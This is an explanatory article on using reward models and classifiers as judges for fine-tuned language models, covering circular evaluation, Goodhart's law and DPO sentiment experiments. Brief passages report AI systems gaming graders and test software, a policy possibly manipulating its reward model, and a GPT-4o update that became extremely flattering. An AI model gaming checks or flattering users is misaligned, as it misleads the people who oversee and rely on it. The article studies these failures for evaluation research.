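# Learned classifiers as stand-ins for human judges when evaluating fine-tuned language models, and the problem of circular evaluation

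## What does it mean to let a classifier judge a fine-tuned model, and why is it done?

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word), drawing one, and repeating. Fine-tuning is further training meant to give the model a desired quality, such as more helpful answers, better summaries, or fewer insults. Someone then has to check whether the training worked. Arithmetic can be checked against an answer key, but summaries and conversational replies have none, so the usual standard is what people think of them.

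Asking people to judge a fine-tuned model's outputs is slow and expensive, so researchers very often use a second trained model to score each output or pick the better of two. "Classifier" is a loose name for all such models. Fine-tuning itself usually relies on the same kind of classifier, and sometimes on the same one, which can make the evaluation circular.

### Fine-tuning from preferences, step by step

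Much of the vocabulary comes from a recipe introduced in an OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) refined the recipe for summaries of Reddit posts. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the model it starts from is called the *reference model*.

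The researchers first sample several outputs for each prompt and ask people which is best. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four outputs at a time, while Stiennon and colleagues showed pairs and released about 65,000 comparisons. Both teams asked for choices rather than scores because people struggle to score outputs consistently, as Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments.

Next comes the *reward model*. The researchers take a copy of the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, and adjust it until the numbers predict the human choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

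$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$, where $A$ is the output the labeller chose. (With four options, the denominator has four terms.) Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in the dataset averaged zero. A reward of 2.3 means nothing on its own, even if a paper reports it as an average.

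With the reward model fixed, the researchers train the policy by reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy produces an output, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The quantity it maximises is not the bare score, though, but

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

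where $\pi(y|x)$ is the policy's probability of producing $y$, $\rho(y|x)$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the *KL divergence*, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two models are identical. At 10 nats, the figure Ziegler and colleagues aimed for when training a model to write cheerful prose, a typical output is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

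According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, since the scores may not mean much for outputs that are very different. The best possible policy under this objective is $\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the reference model reweighted by the scorer, including wherever the scorer is wrong.

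Teams often repeat this loop. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, describes five successive versions of the policy and over a million human comparisons, collected in weekly batches. The team kept collecting comparisons because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs from a newer policy than the ones that produced its training data.

There is also a way to use a reward model without training the policy at all. In *best-of-n* sampling, the reference model generates $n$ outputs, the reward model scores them, and the researcher keeps the top one. The usual formula for how far this moves the output distribution is

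$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 1.2 nats for $n = 8$, 3.2 for 64 and 5.2 for 512. Many papers have treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with just two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, however large $n$ gets, while the formula grows without limit. For long texts, where the same output hardly ever turns up twice in $n$ draws, the formula is close enough. Its attraction is that it puts best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one axis, and researchers customarily compare methods by plotting quality against KL divergence.

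### The judges and what they measure

A *judge* is any model whose scores researchers report as the evaluation result. A reward model can serve as a judge without modification. Researchers run it on the policy's answers to a set of test prompts and record the scores.

An attribute classifier learns from labelled examples to detect only one property of a text, most often sentiment or toxicity, and outputs a score, such as the probability that a passage is hostile. Ziegler and colleagues trained one on Amazon reviews and used the log odds that a review was positive as its score. The Llama 2 team ran a toxicity classifier on their model's pretraining text and found that about 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher.

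A *language-model judge* needs no special training. The researcher prompts a general model, such as GPT-4, with a question and two answers and asks which is better. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* dates the practice to the chat era of 2022 and 2023, when test questions became too open-ended to grade with an answer key.

All of these yield one of two measures. The *mean score* is the average over the test prompts. The *win rate* is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the judge rates one model's output above another's. The two can disagree, because a few extreme scores will move the mean but barely change the win rate, and a model that is only slightly better on every prompt can have a win rate of 100%. When there are ties, a model can also win less than half of its comparisons and still win more often than it loses. When human raters compared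 the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT, it won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

### Why not just ask people?

Teams use classifiers in place of human judges mostly because they are cheaper. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of a language model's verdict at under a cent. Suppose a team wants to plot one curve showing how quality changes during training, with 20 checkpoints (saved copies of the policy), 1,000 prompts for each and three raters per prompt. That requires 60,000 human judgements, which would cost at least $60,000. A single pass by a language-model judge would cost less than $200. A paper usually needs many such curves, for different settings of $\beta$, model sizes and random seeds.

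The cost of human labellers also limits what researchers can conclude from their work. Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting labels and found a three-point gap on a word-overlap measure of summary quality. They conceded that the gap might be largely noise, which they could not check because repeating runs with human labellers was too expensive. In experiments where a sentiment classifier replaced the labellers, they used five random seeds.

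Human judging also takes longer to arrange. Lambert writes that labelling companies schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, and that the preference data from even a small contract, around $500,000, might arrive in batches over six weeks. A reward model is already on the team's own machines and can score a new checkpoint the same afternoon.

A fixed reward model is also repeatable, in that it will give the same text the same score next year. Human labellers come and go, and the ones who stay may change their standards. Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of control comparison in most batches to check for this, and found the results roughly constant. The advantage is smaller than it looks, since the policy's outputs still vary from one run to the next. In the lecture, Lambert reports a standard deviation of 1.24 points across repeated runs of AlpacaEval 3, which belongs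 to a family of benchmarks that rely on a language-model judge.

The last reason is that human labels are noisy. On four-way choices, the researchers who ran OpenAI's 2019 experiments agreed with each other only about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, where guessing would give 25%. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their labellers much more closely, and reported 77% agreement between labellers and researchers and 73% among the researchers. These choices were between two summaries, so guessing would give 50%. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 100, agreement among researchers was almost the same in both studies (47 and 46), while agreement with hired labellers on Reddit summaries rose from 28 to 54. So careful management helps a lot, but people who understand the task and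 are trying still disagree.

A classifier can agree with human labellers about as often as they agree with one another and still make different kinds of error. When tested on news articles, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, while the labellers matched one another 66.9% of the time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, and data from AI models the reverse. Random disagreement among people averages out as the sample grows. But a classifier that overrates long answers will overrate them in every comparison, so a bigger sample makes the result more precise without correcting the bias.

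Calling human judges "low-bias" probably overstates their reliability, at least when they are in a hurry. On Reddit posts, labellers preferred the summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' policy to human-written ones 96% of the time. The policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences out of the post. Copied sentences are usually accurate, and checking for copying is quick, so labellers who relied on that check could work fast. This was not what the researchers had wanted, and they called it perilous to evaluate a policy with the same group of labellers whose choices had trained it. The problem can arise without a classifier, but using one as the judge makes it much easier to fall into.

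### One model, three jobs

Researchers can use a scoring model to train a language model, to choose among outputs or checkpoints, and to produce the results they publish. The Llama 2 team used one family of reward models for all three. They trained the policy with PPO and by fine-tuning it on the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. To save money and time, they first compared each round's policy variants by improvement in reward. They also plotted the policy's win rate against ChatGPT, using their own reward models as the judge. The win rate passed 50% for both helpfulness and safety after the third version.

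The team acknowledged that the judge might favour their model, cited Goodhart's law (when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure), and repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. Their model's lead shrank, but its latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human raters, using a different set of prompts, rated the two models about equal. The team also checked their scores against another reward model, trained on open-source preference data, and saw no divergence. However, the main reward models had also been trained on open-source preference data, which weakens this check.

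Selection is the most easily overlooked use of a judge because it doesn't update any weights. Choosing the best of 20 checkpoints by a judge's score is best-of-n applied to checkpoints instead of outputs, so the winner's score will partly reflect luck. Lambert's lecture describes this as normal practice. It says that labs use evaluation scores to choose data mixes, training settings and which checkpoint to release, and that they treat evaluations more as a training target than as a way to monitor progress.

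Sometimes the same models are deliberately used both to label the training data and to judge the result. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for cheap experiments on preference training, uses language models as simulated annotators. A pool of these models labels the training comparisons, with some random noise added. The same pool, without the noise, then judges the finished policy against an OpenAI model. The developers also trained some policies on human preferences and had people evaluate them, which provides a way to test whether the simulation can be trusted.

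Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same technology, because both take in generated text, return a goodness score and aim to match human judgement. Before reward models became common, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems directly on word-overlap metrics, and the systems produced disfluent text with excellent scores. Yet researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other. Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keywords in titles and abstracts. Citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to work in their own field. Keyword matching is crude and must miss some relevant citations, but the venues of the cited papers showed a similar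 split.

Because research on reward models and research on metrics are separate, useful baselines can be missed. On a hard translation test for reward models, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters scored 86% from English into Chinese, against 80% for GPT-4o, though it did clearly worse from Chinese into English. Nobody had included such a metric as a baseline. Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods and build reward models and metrics with the same care, but not use one in place of the other, because of Goodhart's law.

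A *training scorer* is any model whose scores or labels guide training, filtering or selection. An evaluation is *circular* if the judge is the training scorer, or if it shares the training scorer's errors because the two learned from overlapping comparisons, were built from the same pretrained model, or have a common design, such as following the same written instructions. A *held-out judge* is one that was not the training scorer, but it may still share the training scorer's errors. A circular result can be correct, since the policy may really have improved, but the score would probably have gone up even if it had not.

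## How does scoring with the training signal inflate a result?

Suppose every output has a true quality $X$, the score people would give it after careful thought, and the training scorer gives it $X$ plus an error $Z$. The error is fixed for a given text, so it is random only in the sense that nobody knows in advance which texts the scorer overrates. Training raises the sum $X + Z$ without distinguishing the two parts, so the model learns to produce some outputs that are good, some that are overrated, and many that are a bit of both.

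### How much of a high score is real

The answer depends on how widely the two parts vary. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected true quality of an output with score $s$:

$$E[X \mid X+Z=s] = E[X] + \big(s - E[X] - E[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The formula is exact if $X$ and $Z$ are independent and both follow a normal distribution. The best prediction of $X$ from the score is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of $X$ with the score, divided by the score's variance. Because $Z$ is independent of $X$, the covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$ and the score's variance is $\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)$. If $Z$ is not normal but always stays close to its mean, the formula still holds approximately. Gao and colleagues interpret the fraction to mean that optimisation raises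 true quality and selects for error in proportion to their variances.

For example, let $X$ and $Z$ be independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the fraction is one half. Given two random outputs, this scorer ranks the better one higher 75% of the time, which is not especially bad. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the best accuracy of real reward models on unseen human comparisons at 60 to 75%, although some of those misses come from noise in the human labels.

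Suppose the policy is best-of-16, with the training scorer picking the winner. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, so the winning score averages $1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.50$. The reference model averages 0, so if the training scorer is also the judge, the researchers will report a gain of 2.50. By the formula, half of that, 1.25, is true quality. The other 1.25 is error, because picking the highest score favors candidates that the scorer overrates, even though its errors average zero across all candidates. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

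Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty $\beta$ gives the same split. Its best possible policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. This reweighting raises the mean of a standard normal variable by $1/\beta$, and it acts on $X$ and $Z$ separately. With $\beta$ at 0.8, the means of $X$ and $Z$ each rise by 1.25 and the mean score rises by 2.50, as before.

More optimisation makes the overstatement larger. For best-of-1,000, the reported gain is 4.58 and the true gain is 2.29. The policy is better than best-of-16, but the overstatement grows from 1.25 to 2.29.

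Now suppose the researchers use a held-out judge that scores each output as $X + Z'$, where $Z'$ also has a standard deviation of 1 and has a correlation of 0.5 with $Z$. When the training scorer overrates an output by 1.25, the held-out judge overrates it by about 0.62 on average. The reported gain is then 1.87, which is closer than 2.50 to the true gain of 1.25 but still 50% too high. In general, the overstatement is 1.25 times the correlation between the two sets of errors.

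### When the better method loses

Inflation does harm mainly because methods differ in how much they exploit the scorer. Suppose a rival team ignores the scorer and fine-tunes on better human-written examples. Its policy gains 1.5 in true quality, and the average error on its outputs stays at zero under every judge. This policy is the better one, but it loses the comparison unless the judge's errors are nearly independent of the scorer's.

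| Judge | Gain of best-of-16 | Gain of rival | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training scorer | 2.50 | 1.50 | best-of-16 |
| Held-out judge, error correlation 0.5 | 1.87 | 1.50 | best-of-16 |
| Held-out judge, error correlation 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | tie |
| Held-out judge, independent errors | 1.25 | 1.50 | rival |

The ranking by win rate also reverses. On the training scorer, best-of-16 beats a single output from the reference model 94% of the time, and the rival (if it adds 1.5 to every output) does so 77% of the time. By true quality, best-of-16 wins about 83% of the time and the rival about 86%.

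Applying the formula to halve every score would not repair the comparison either, because the right discount depends on how each policy got its score. Halving would correct the best-of-16 result to 1.25, but it would also cut the rival's real gain of 1.5 to 0.75.

A simulation based on a search-engine contest shows both the inflation and the disagreement over rankings. At the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference, 75 systems retrieved passages for a set of queries, and both people and a language-model judge called UMBRELA graded the passages for relevance. The two resulting system rankings agreed closely. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, then simulated what would happen if every team built UMBRELA into its system. They re-sorted each system's passages by UMBRELA's grades and evaluated the new lists twice, once with the human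 grades and once with the same UMBRELA grades.

Re-sorting consistently improved the systems' scores with the human grades, so the training signal was useful. But on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems now scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades and between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human grades. Among the 60 best systems, the two evaluations disagreed on the order of 18% of pairs, up from 8%. Among the top five, UMBRELA's grades put seven of the ten pairs in the wrong order, giving a rank correlation of −0.40.

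The result for the top five deserves little weight because people had judged only 27 queries and the best systems were very close together. Sorting every list by the same grades also makes the systems more alike, which would reduce agreement between any two noisy judges. The near-perfect scores are easier to interpret, because a list sorted by a set of grades is bound to do well when it is scored with those same grades.

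This inflation mostly harms unusual methods. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which also deals with search, warns that a language-model judge may unfairly penalise new ranking methods that depart from how it assesses relevance. In the worked example's terms, these methods may have a high $X$ but do nothing to raise $Z$.

### Why fresh test prompts do not help

The standard protection against flattering results in machine learning is to test a model on data it never saw in training. This works against *overfitting*, where a model memorises its training examples and then does worse on new ones. Lambert distinguishes this from *overoptimisation*, in which the policy does learn to get higher scores, but the scores no longer reflect what users want. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert adds that the scores also improve on the validation set, and calls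 this a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem.

In the worked example, if the researchers run best-of-16 on 1,000 new prompts, the policy will again generate 16 candidates for each and pick a winner whose score reflects both real quality and overrating. The average score will again be 2.50, give or take about 0.02, although the true gain is still 1.25.

Gao and colleagues suggest that both problems fit in one framework if we treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the imperfect measure. The error in that measure comes from the chance selection of examples, so a new sample replaces it with a different error, whereas replacing a classifier's own error requires a different judge.

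Neuroscientists use the term *double dipping* for a closely related mistake, using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found double dipping in 57 of them (42%). They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion might be small or affect only a side result.

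To show how large the effect could be, they used scans of people looking at pictures of objects and tried to work out from activity in one brain region which category of object a person was seeing and which of two tasks the person was doing. They first used all of the data to select only the voxels (small cubes of the scanned volume) that responded differently between conditions. Then they split the data, fitted a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy was above 90% for both category and task, where guessing would give 50%. The same procedure did just as well on random numbers.

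When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance on both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy on the object category fell to about 75%, which was still a real effect. The circular analysis had made the spurious task result look as good as the real category result. They called circularity "the error that beautifies results" and pointed out that authors, reviewers and editors all have reasons to like what it produces.

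Their main remedy was to use independent data for the final analysis. That is enough for brain scans because the noise differs from one scan to the next. But a classifier will overrate the same kinds of text on any set of prompts, so researchers need a second judge whose errors are unrelated to the first's.

### When optimisation makes the policy worse

In the worked example, true quality never falls, however much the model is optimised, because a higher score always predicts higher quality. But when Gao and colleagues optimised against real reward models, quality as measured by a larger reward model rose and then fell. They concluded that the errors must have had a less convenient distribution or that some other mechanism was also at work.

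*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of a goal and an error, and shows that the harm can depend on how the error is distributed. With normally distributed errors, the harm is weak. But if very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, and the error has a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal correlate negatively among the highest scores. A modestly high score is still a good sign, but an extremely high one usually results from a very large error. For best-of-$n$ and similar methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes tuning $n$ to stop at the "hacking threshold", beyond which more selection distorts the outputs without raising true quality.

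*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four possible mechanisms. The worked example covers only one of them, *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable because any inexact measure has some error to select for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that picks players on height alone, and describes it as probably the easiest kind to beat, since one can estimate how much to discount a high score.

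*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation produces outputs unlike those on which researchers observed the link between score and quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better. The model gives higher scores to longer answers without limit, so the policy writes answers far longer than any in the data, past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline they observed. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. The worked example cannot produce an extremal failure, because $X$ and $Z$ keep the same relationship at every score.

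*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated, but raising the measure does not bring the goal closer. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both long and good. A reward model may learn to reward length, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative. Unlike in the extremal example, extra length does not help even within the ordinary range. Gao and colleagues expect causal failures to look much like regressional ones on a graph of score against quality, so the worked example is a fair approximation of their effect, though it leaves out their cause.

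In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. The University of Waterloo's team did this at the 2024 retrieval contest to make a point. According to Clarke and Dietz, the team pooled the top passages from 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o grade and compare them, and submitted the result. The entry came fifth by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by the human ones. The team used a published prompt other than UMBRELA's, so it did not need access to the exact judge.

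A policy could also act as the adversary and seek out the scorer's errors, in which case they no longer behave like noise. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3-series models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model strategically, and warned that their results might not hold for models that were. Lambert's lecture describes more recent models, trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, that exploit the graders and test software instead of solving the task.

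### How a judge comes to share the scorer's errors

A judge inflates the result to the extent that its errors correlate with what the training selected for. Several kinds of connection between the judge and the training can cause this. The order below, from strongest to weakest, is based mostly on reasoning about how each one works, and particular cases could well not follow it.

If the same model is both scorer and judge, the correlation between their scores is 1. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, compare this to evaluating BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by matching words, against its own rankings. If the organisers of a test declared BM25's top ten documents to be the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score, and nobody would accept the result. In machine translation, this practice is called metric interference. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025)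 cites earlier findings that when a system uses a learned metric to choose among candidate translations, that metric overestimates the system's quality and correlates less well with human judgements.

Two reward models trained on the same preference data can share errors even if they differ in size and random starting weights, because both learn from the same mislabelled pairs and accidents of sampling. If longer answers happened to win most of the comparisons, both models will probably overrate length. Lambert and Calandra warn that the reward, the evaluation and the measured agreement with preferences can quickly contaminate one another unless researchers isolate the parts of the process.

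The third connection is that one model learned from the other's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a version with no training scorer. One language model writes example answers, a smaller student model learns to imitate them, and a judge related to the writer evaluates the student. The student picks up the writer's style, format and wording along with whatever it learns about the task, and the judge tends to score those features favorably. The judge may have been fine-tuned from the writer or trained on its outputs, or the writer may have been derived from the judge in one of these ways.

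A common base model or model family is a looser tie. Models in one family usually share an architecture and much of their pretraining data, so they may also share preferences that didn't come from any preference dataset. Li and colleagues found that the bias was greater when the writer and the judge were more closely related. A shared design can have a similar effect. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), on the automatic evaluation of written reports, points out that circularity can be unintentional, since a system and its judge may happen to rely on the same language model or on similar prompts. To guard against this, it uses models from two families, Claude and Llama.

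Judge and scorer can also share human errors when they learn from different comparisons made by the same annotators. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded copying because it was easy to check, and they would have passed that preference on to any reward model trained on their comparisons. The update that made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model extremely flattering in April 2025 may be a larger example. According to Lambert's lecture, the reward included a model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and testers in a live comparison preferred the updated version. Expert testers had said that it felt off, and OpenAI withdrew it after three days. If the users who supplied the ratings and the testers in the live comparison both liked flattery, the comparison could not reveal the problem.

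The definition of true quality also fits this case poorly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to match what they want, and that the experiments exclude this source of error. Treating human choices as $X$ hides any mistake that people make consistently.

The weakest connection is usually choosing checkpoints or prompts by the judge's score, because this selects among a few candidates rather than millions of possible texts. Suppose, in the units of the worked example, that 20 checkpoints are equally good, their outputs vary in score as much as the reference model's, and each is scored on its own 1,000 prompts. Each checkpoint's average score will typically miss its true value by about 0.045, and the best of the 20 will look about 0.08 better than it is. This error is small compared with 1.25, and fresh prompts will remove it because it is ordinary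 overfitting. Fresh prompts will not help if the checkpoints also differ in how far they exploit the judge, because the highest score may then belong to the one that exploits it most. The choice of test prompts can also inflate a result, and Lambert and Calandra note that a team can easily pick prompts that suit its own model.

A result obtained this way can still hold up when other judges rescore it. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) describes a method that searches for good prompts by comparing them in pairs. In one question-answering experiment, Llama 3.3 both guided the search and scored the winning prompts. To test for circularity, the researchers took ten prompts from their method and ten from a competing one, and had judges from other model families rescore the same answers. Llama 3.3 had given the new method an average of 4.68 and the competing one 4.50, and every other judge also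 scored the new method higher. Both sets of prompts seem to have come from searches guided by Llama 3.3, so any inflation probably raised both scores and partly cancelled out. A comparison with prompts written by people would have been a harder test.

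## When may a classifier's score count as the truth?

Some experiments have no classifier error $Z$, because the researchers define true quality as the classifier's score. They might choose a sentiment classifier, declare that a higher score is better, and measure how well different training methods raise it. This is legitimate for a claim about optimisation, such as "this method is good at maximising whatever reward it is given". A claim about preference, such as "people like this method's outputs better", also needs separate evidence that the classifier's scores track what people like. Readers can mistake a graph that supports only the first claim for evidence of the second, especially when the reward has a name like "positive sentiment".

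### A simulated labeller

Ziegler and colleagues built a mock task to find out how many human choices their method needs. The policy had to continue passages from books by 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its reward was the log odds from their Amazon-review classifier. Instead of a person, a simulated human always picked the continuation with the highest classifier score.

The researchers had the simulated human's reward function, which real labellers cannot write down for themselves. They could therefore train one policy directly on the classifier's scores and another on a reward model that had learned only from the simulated human's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries to the simulated human, the second policy scored nearly as well as the first.

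They could also estimate the best score that any policy could reach. The optimal policy, as before, is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) = \frac{\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{C(x)}$$

where $C(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs. To see why it is optimal, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the training objective:

$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \beta \log C(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{opt}})$$

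The first term on the right does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi_{\text{opt}}$. Any other policy falls short of the maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{opt}}$.

Sampling can estimate the sum over all possible continuations, which is too large to compute exactly. Ziegler and colleagues drew many continuations from the reference model, weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and took the weighted average of their scores. This becomes impractical when the optimal policy is far from the reference model, because a few very rare samples then carry nearly all the weight. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 3,000 at 8 nats and nearly 500 million at 20. Where this estimate was practical, their policies fell well short of the optimum after two million training continuations,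 the usual length of a run, and longer training closed most of the gap.

All of this is good evidence about optimisation. To test preference, the researchers asked labellers to pick the most "positive and happy" continuations, trained a policy on 5,000 of these choices, and compared it with one trained on the Amazon classifier. Three labellers voted on each of 1,024 passages, and they preferred the policy trained on human choices 77% of the time.

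The comparison somewhat favours the winning policy, because the same labelling company supplied both the choices used to train it and the final verdicts. Ziegler and colleagues also gave no error bars, because they had no estimate of how much the result would vary between training runs. Still, the policy trained on the classifier lost badly, even though it had direct access to the score that had been declared the truth. One likely reason is that a classifier trained on product reviews is a poor guide to what sounds happy in a novel.

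The mock task wasn't a good guide to the number of labels either. It had suggested that at least 20,000 were needed, but with real people, 5,000 choices worked about as well as 20,000 (the two policies split their comparisons 48% to 52%). The two results are not strictly comparable, because the mock task used a smaller model and a stricter test, which was to nearly match direct training on the reward. Still, anyone who used the mock task to decide how many human labels to buy would have bought too many.

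### One classifier in every role

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a training method, DPO, that uses the same formula for the optimal policy in reverse. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must be

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)} + \beta \log C(x)$$

The term $\beta \log C(x)$ is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula then predicts which output the labeller will choose using only the policy's own probabilities. DPO adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

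Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this shortcut optimises as well as PPO does by having a model write film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, an older OpenAI model, on IMDb film reviews, then gave it 25,000 review openings of two to eight tokens and sampled four completions for each. Pairing the four completions in every possible way gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total. They used a publicly available sentiment classifier, which they called the ground-truth reward model, to label the more positive completion in each pair.

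A baseline called PPO-GT trained directly on the same classifier's scores rather than on a reward model learned from the comparisons. The classifier also scored every method's results. In 22 training runs covering several methods and settings, the researchers recorded the policy's average score and its KL divergence from the reference model every 100 steps. Each measurement is a point on a graph of reward against KL. The upper edge of a method's points is its *reward-KL frontier*, the highest reward it reached at each level of KL divergence. DPO had the highest frontier, above even PPO-GT's.

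This evaluation is formally as circular as possible, since the judge is also the training scorer. That is acceptable for a claim about optimisation, because the score is the quality by definition, so there is no gap between them to inflate the result. A held-out judge would make the test worse, because it would lower a method's score for succeeding at its assigned task. DPO won with less access to the judge than PPO-GT had. It learned only which of two completions scored higher, while PPO-GT used the scores themselves. Rafailov and colleagues also limited their reliance on this design. They noted that the true reward is unknown in the real world, and for summaries and dialogue they used win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

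The case against the experiment is mostly about how people interpret its result. The paper's abstract describes the result as a better ability to control the sentiment of generated text, which sounds like something a reader would notice, but no human readers judged the text. The researchers did not quite treat the classifier's scores as true by definition. They say they chose a larger classifier because they found the default one's rewards "somewhat inaccurate", and a score can be inaccurate only if it ought to match something else.

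The simulated labels were also cleaner than real ones, because the classifier was always consistent and human labellers often disagree. So even as a test of optimisation, the experiment covers only the easy case in which every label is correct.

### Is drift a fair price?

A separate objection concerns the use of KL divergence as the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare how much different algorithms have optimised, because KL grows so differently from one algorithm to another. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the reference model, and its KL grows roughly with $\log n$. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without changing the score. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

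This effect could be large for the film reviews. Suppose the reference model writes a positive review half the time. A policy that kept only the positive reviews, in their original proportions, would have a KL of just $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Even if only one review in 20 were positive, the KL would be $\log 20$, or 3.0 nats. Yet Rafailov and colleagues set the KL targets for their PPO runs at 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. If a policy has drifted 9 nats and still gets a mediocre score, most of that drift must come from changes in something other than sentiment.

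Whether this counts against PPO depends on the claim. Both methods are supposed to maximise an objective that includes the KL penalty, so wasted drift is a real failure to optimise it, and the frontier is a fair way to show that. Gao and colleagues' warning is about a different use of KL, as a measure of effort. But the frontier is weak evidence about what readers would think, because KL does not show whether the extra drift is a harmless change of topic or wording, or gibberish.

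Gao and colleagues also found that an apparent improvement in the frontier may not be real. In their simulations, a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and they trained the policy on a smaller one. Adding a KL penalty raised the score that the smaller model gave at any given KL, but did not measurably raise the gold score. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on training settings. If it holds more widely, a method could improve its frontier on a sentiment classifier without improving it according to the people the classifier stands in for.

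### How later work used the design

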